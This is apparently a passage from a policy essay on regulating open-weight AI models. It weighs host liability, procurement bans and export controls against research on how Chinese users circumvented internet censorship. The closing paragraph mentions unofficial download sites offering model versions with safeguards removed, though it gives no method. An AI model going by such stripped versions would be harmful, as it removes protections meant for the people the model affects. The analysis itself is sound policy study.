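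Companies that host open-weight models resemble the booksellers whom Venetian officials inspected. Many customers would rather pay a host than manage servers, so rules for hosts would reach much ordinary use. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often best placed to deal with misuse, and that governments should abandon export controls that do not achieve their aims. According to Sharma, the Trump administration has reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such a rule could stop a careless criminal who relies on a host, but a determined one could rent a server and install the model without telling anyone, because GLM-5.3 fits on part of a single specialised machine.

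Sharma writes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. A defence law passed in December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma doubts that a general ban on downloads would be lawful. Purchasing rules can protect government data, but they do almost nothing about misuse by criminals, because they apply only to agencies and their contractors.

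Sharma points out that countries that adopt Chinese models can keep the weights forever but depend on Chinese developers for better models. Export controls like those Beijing has reportedly considered would cut off these improvements. The supplier has this power because models go out of date quickly, and it would have less if progress slowed or users could improve the old models themselves.

### How much small obstacles matter

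These controls would make a published model less convenient to obtain, but not impossible. Research on Chinese internet censorship shows how much inconvenience can reduce access, and for whom. China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, but people can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which connects them through a computer abroad.

The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) found in *The Impact of Media Censorship* that free access to the uncensored internet alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. According to their 2018 draft, they recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing, set aside the 331 who already used tools to bypass censorship, and gave a random two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to such a tool. The subscription normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

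Only 55 per cent of the students who received free access and nothing else activated it. The others had not just overlooked the message, because 86 per cent of the students who won a free subscription to a video service activated it within a week. Of the students who used the tool actively, fewer than 5 per cent regularly read foreign news.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Two months of newsletters about foreign news sites had little effect. For the next two months, they paid students $2.50 for each correct answer to quizzes on the newspaper's front page. Students began to read it and continued after the payments stopped. By the end of the experiment, 23 per cent of the encouraged students paid to keep their access. Their low interest could therefore change, and the main obstacle seems to have been that they did not know how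 much they would value the information. As Yang told the American Economic Association, researchers have to consider the demand for information as well as the supply.

For open weights, this suggests that removing a model from the main hosting sites could greatly reduce casual use. Most people would not look for a copy elsewhere, just as most students did not look for foreign news. But the study measured ordinary students, who had little idea of the value of foreign news, while a criminal who wants a model for hacking already knows how useful it is. Small obstacles would probably deter curious amateurs and many lawful users, but have much less effect on organised attackers. Their effect on total harm depends on how much of it comes from amateurs, which nobody has measured.

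Sudden restrictions can also teach people to evade earlier ones. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied China's block of the photo-sharing site Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. They collected 419,279 posts tagged with a location in mainland China and counted how many people posted each day before and after the block. The daily average fell from 6,368 users to 3,376, so about 53 per cent carried on, which they could do only by getting round the firewall.

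When China blocked Instagram in 2014, many users had to find a VPN to get back in. VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among the most-downloaded iPhone apps in China. New Twitter accounts in the sample jumped by more than 600 per cent on the day of the block, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the firewall blocked received about 160,000 extra views. Twitter use did not rise in Hong Kong, so the protests there alone do not explain the change. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, because people who only wanted their photographs back also gained access to sites the government had blocked for years. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs, Roberts and colleagues) later found a similar pattern when the pandemic gave people a reason to seek outside news.

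Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect when a ban is sudden, when people cannot easily replace what they have lost, and when evasion is unlikely to be punished. They do not conclude that censorship generally fails. China slowed Google's services for years before blocking them completely in 2014, which may have given users time to switch without learning to use a VPN.

A ban on popular open-weight models would meet these conditions for some users but not others. A company that relied on GLM-5.3 could switch to a closed model, and would have lawyers and auditors who discouraged evasion. A hobbyist or small laboratory that had adapted the model to its own needs would have more trouble replacing it and would face little risk of punishment. Some of these users might turn to unofficial download sites, where they would also find versions with the safeguards removed. A government could reduce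 this risk by announcing the ban in advance and leaving less capable open-weight models available as substitutes, but advance notice would also give everyone time to download the banned model.
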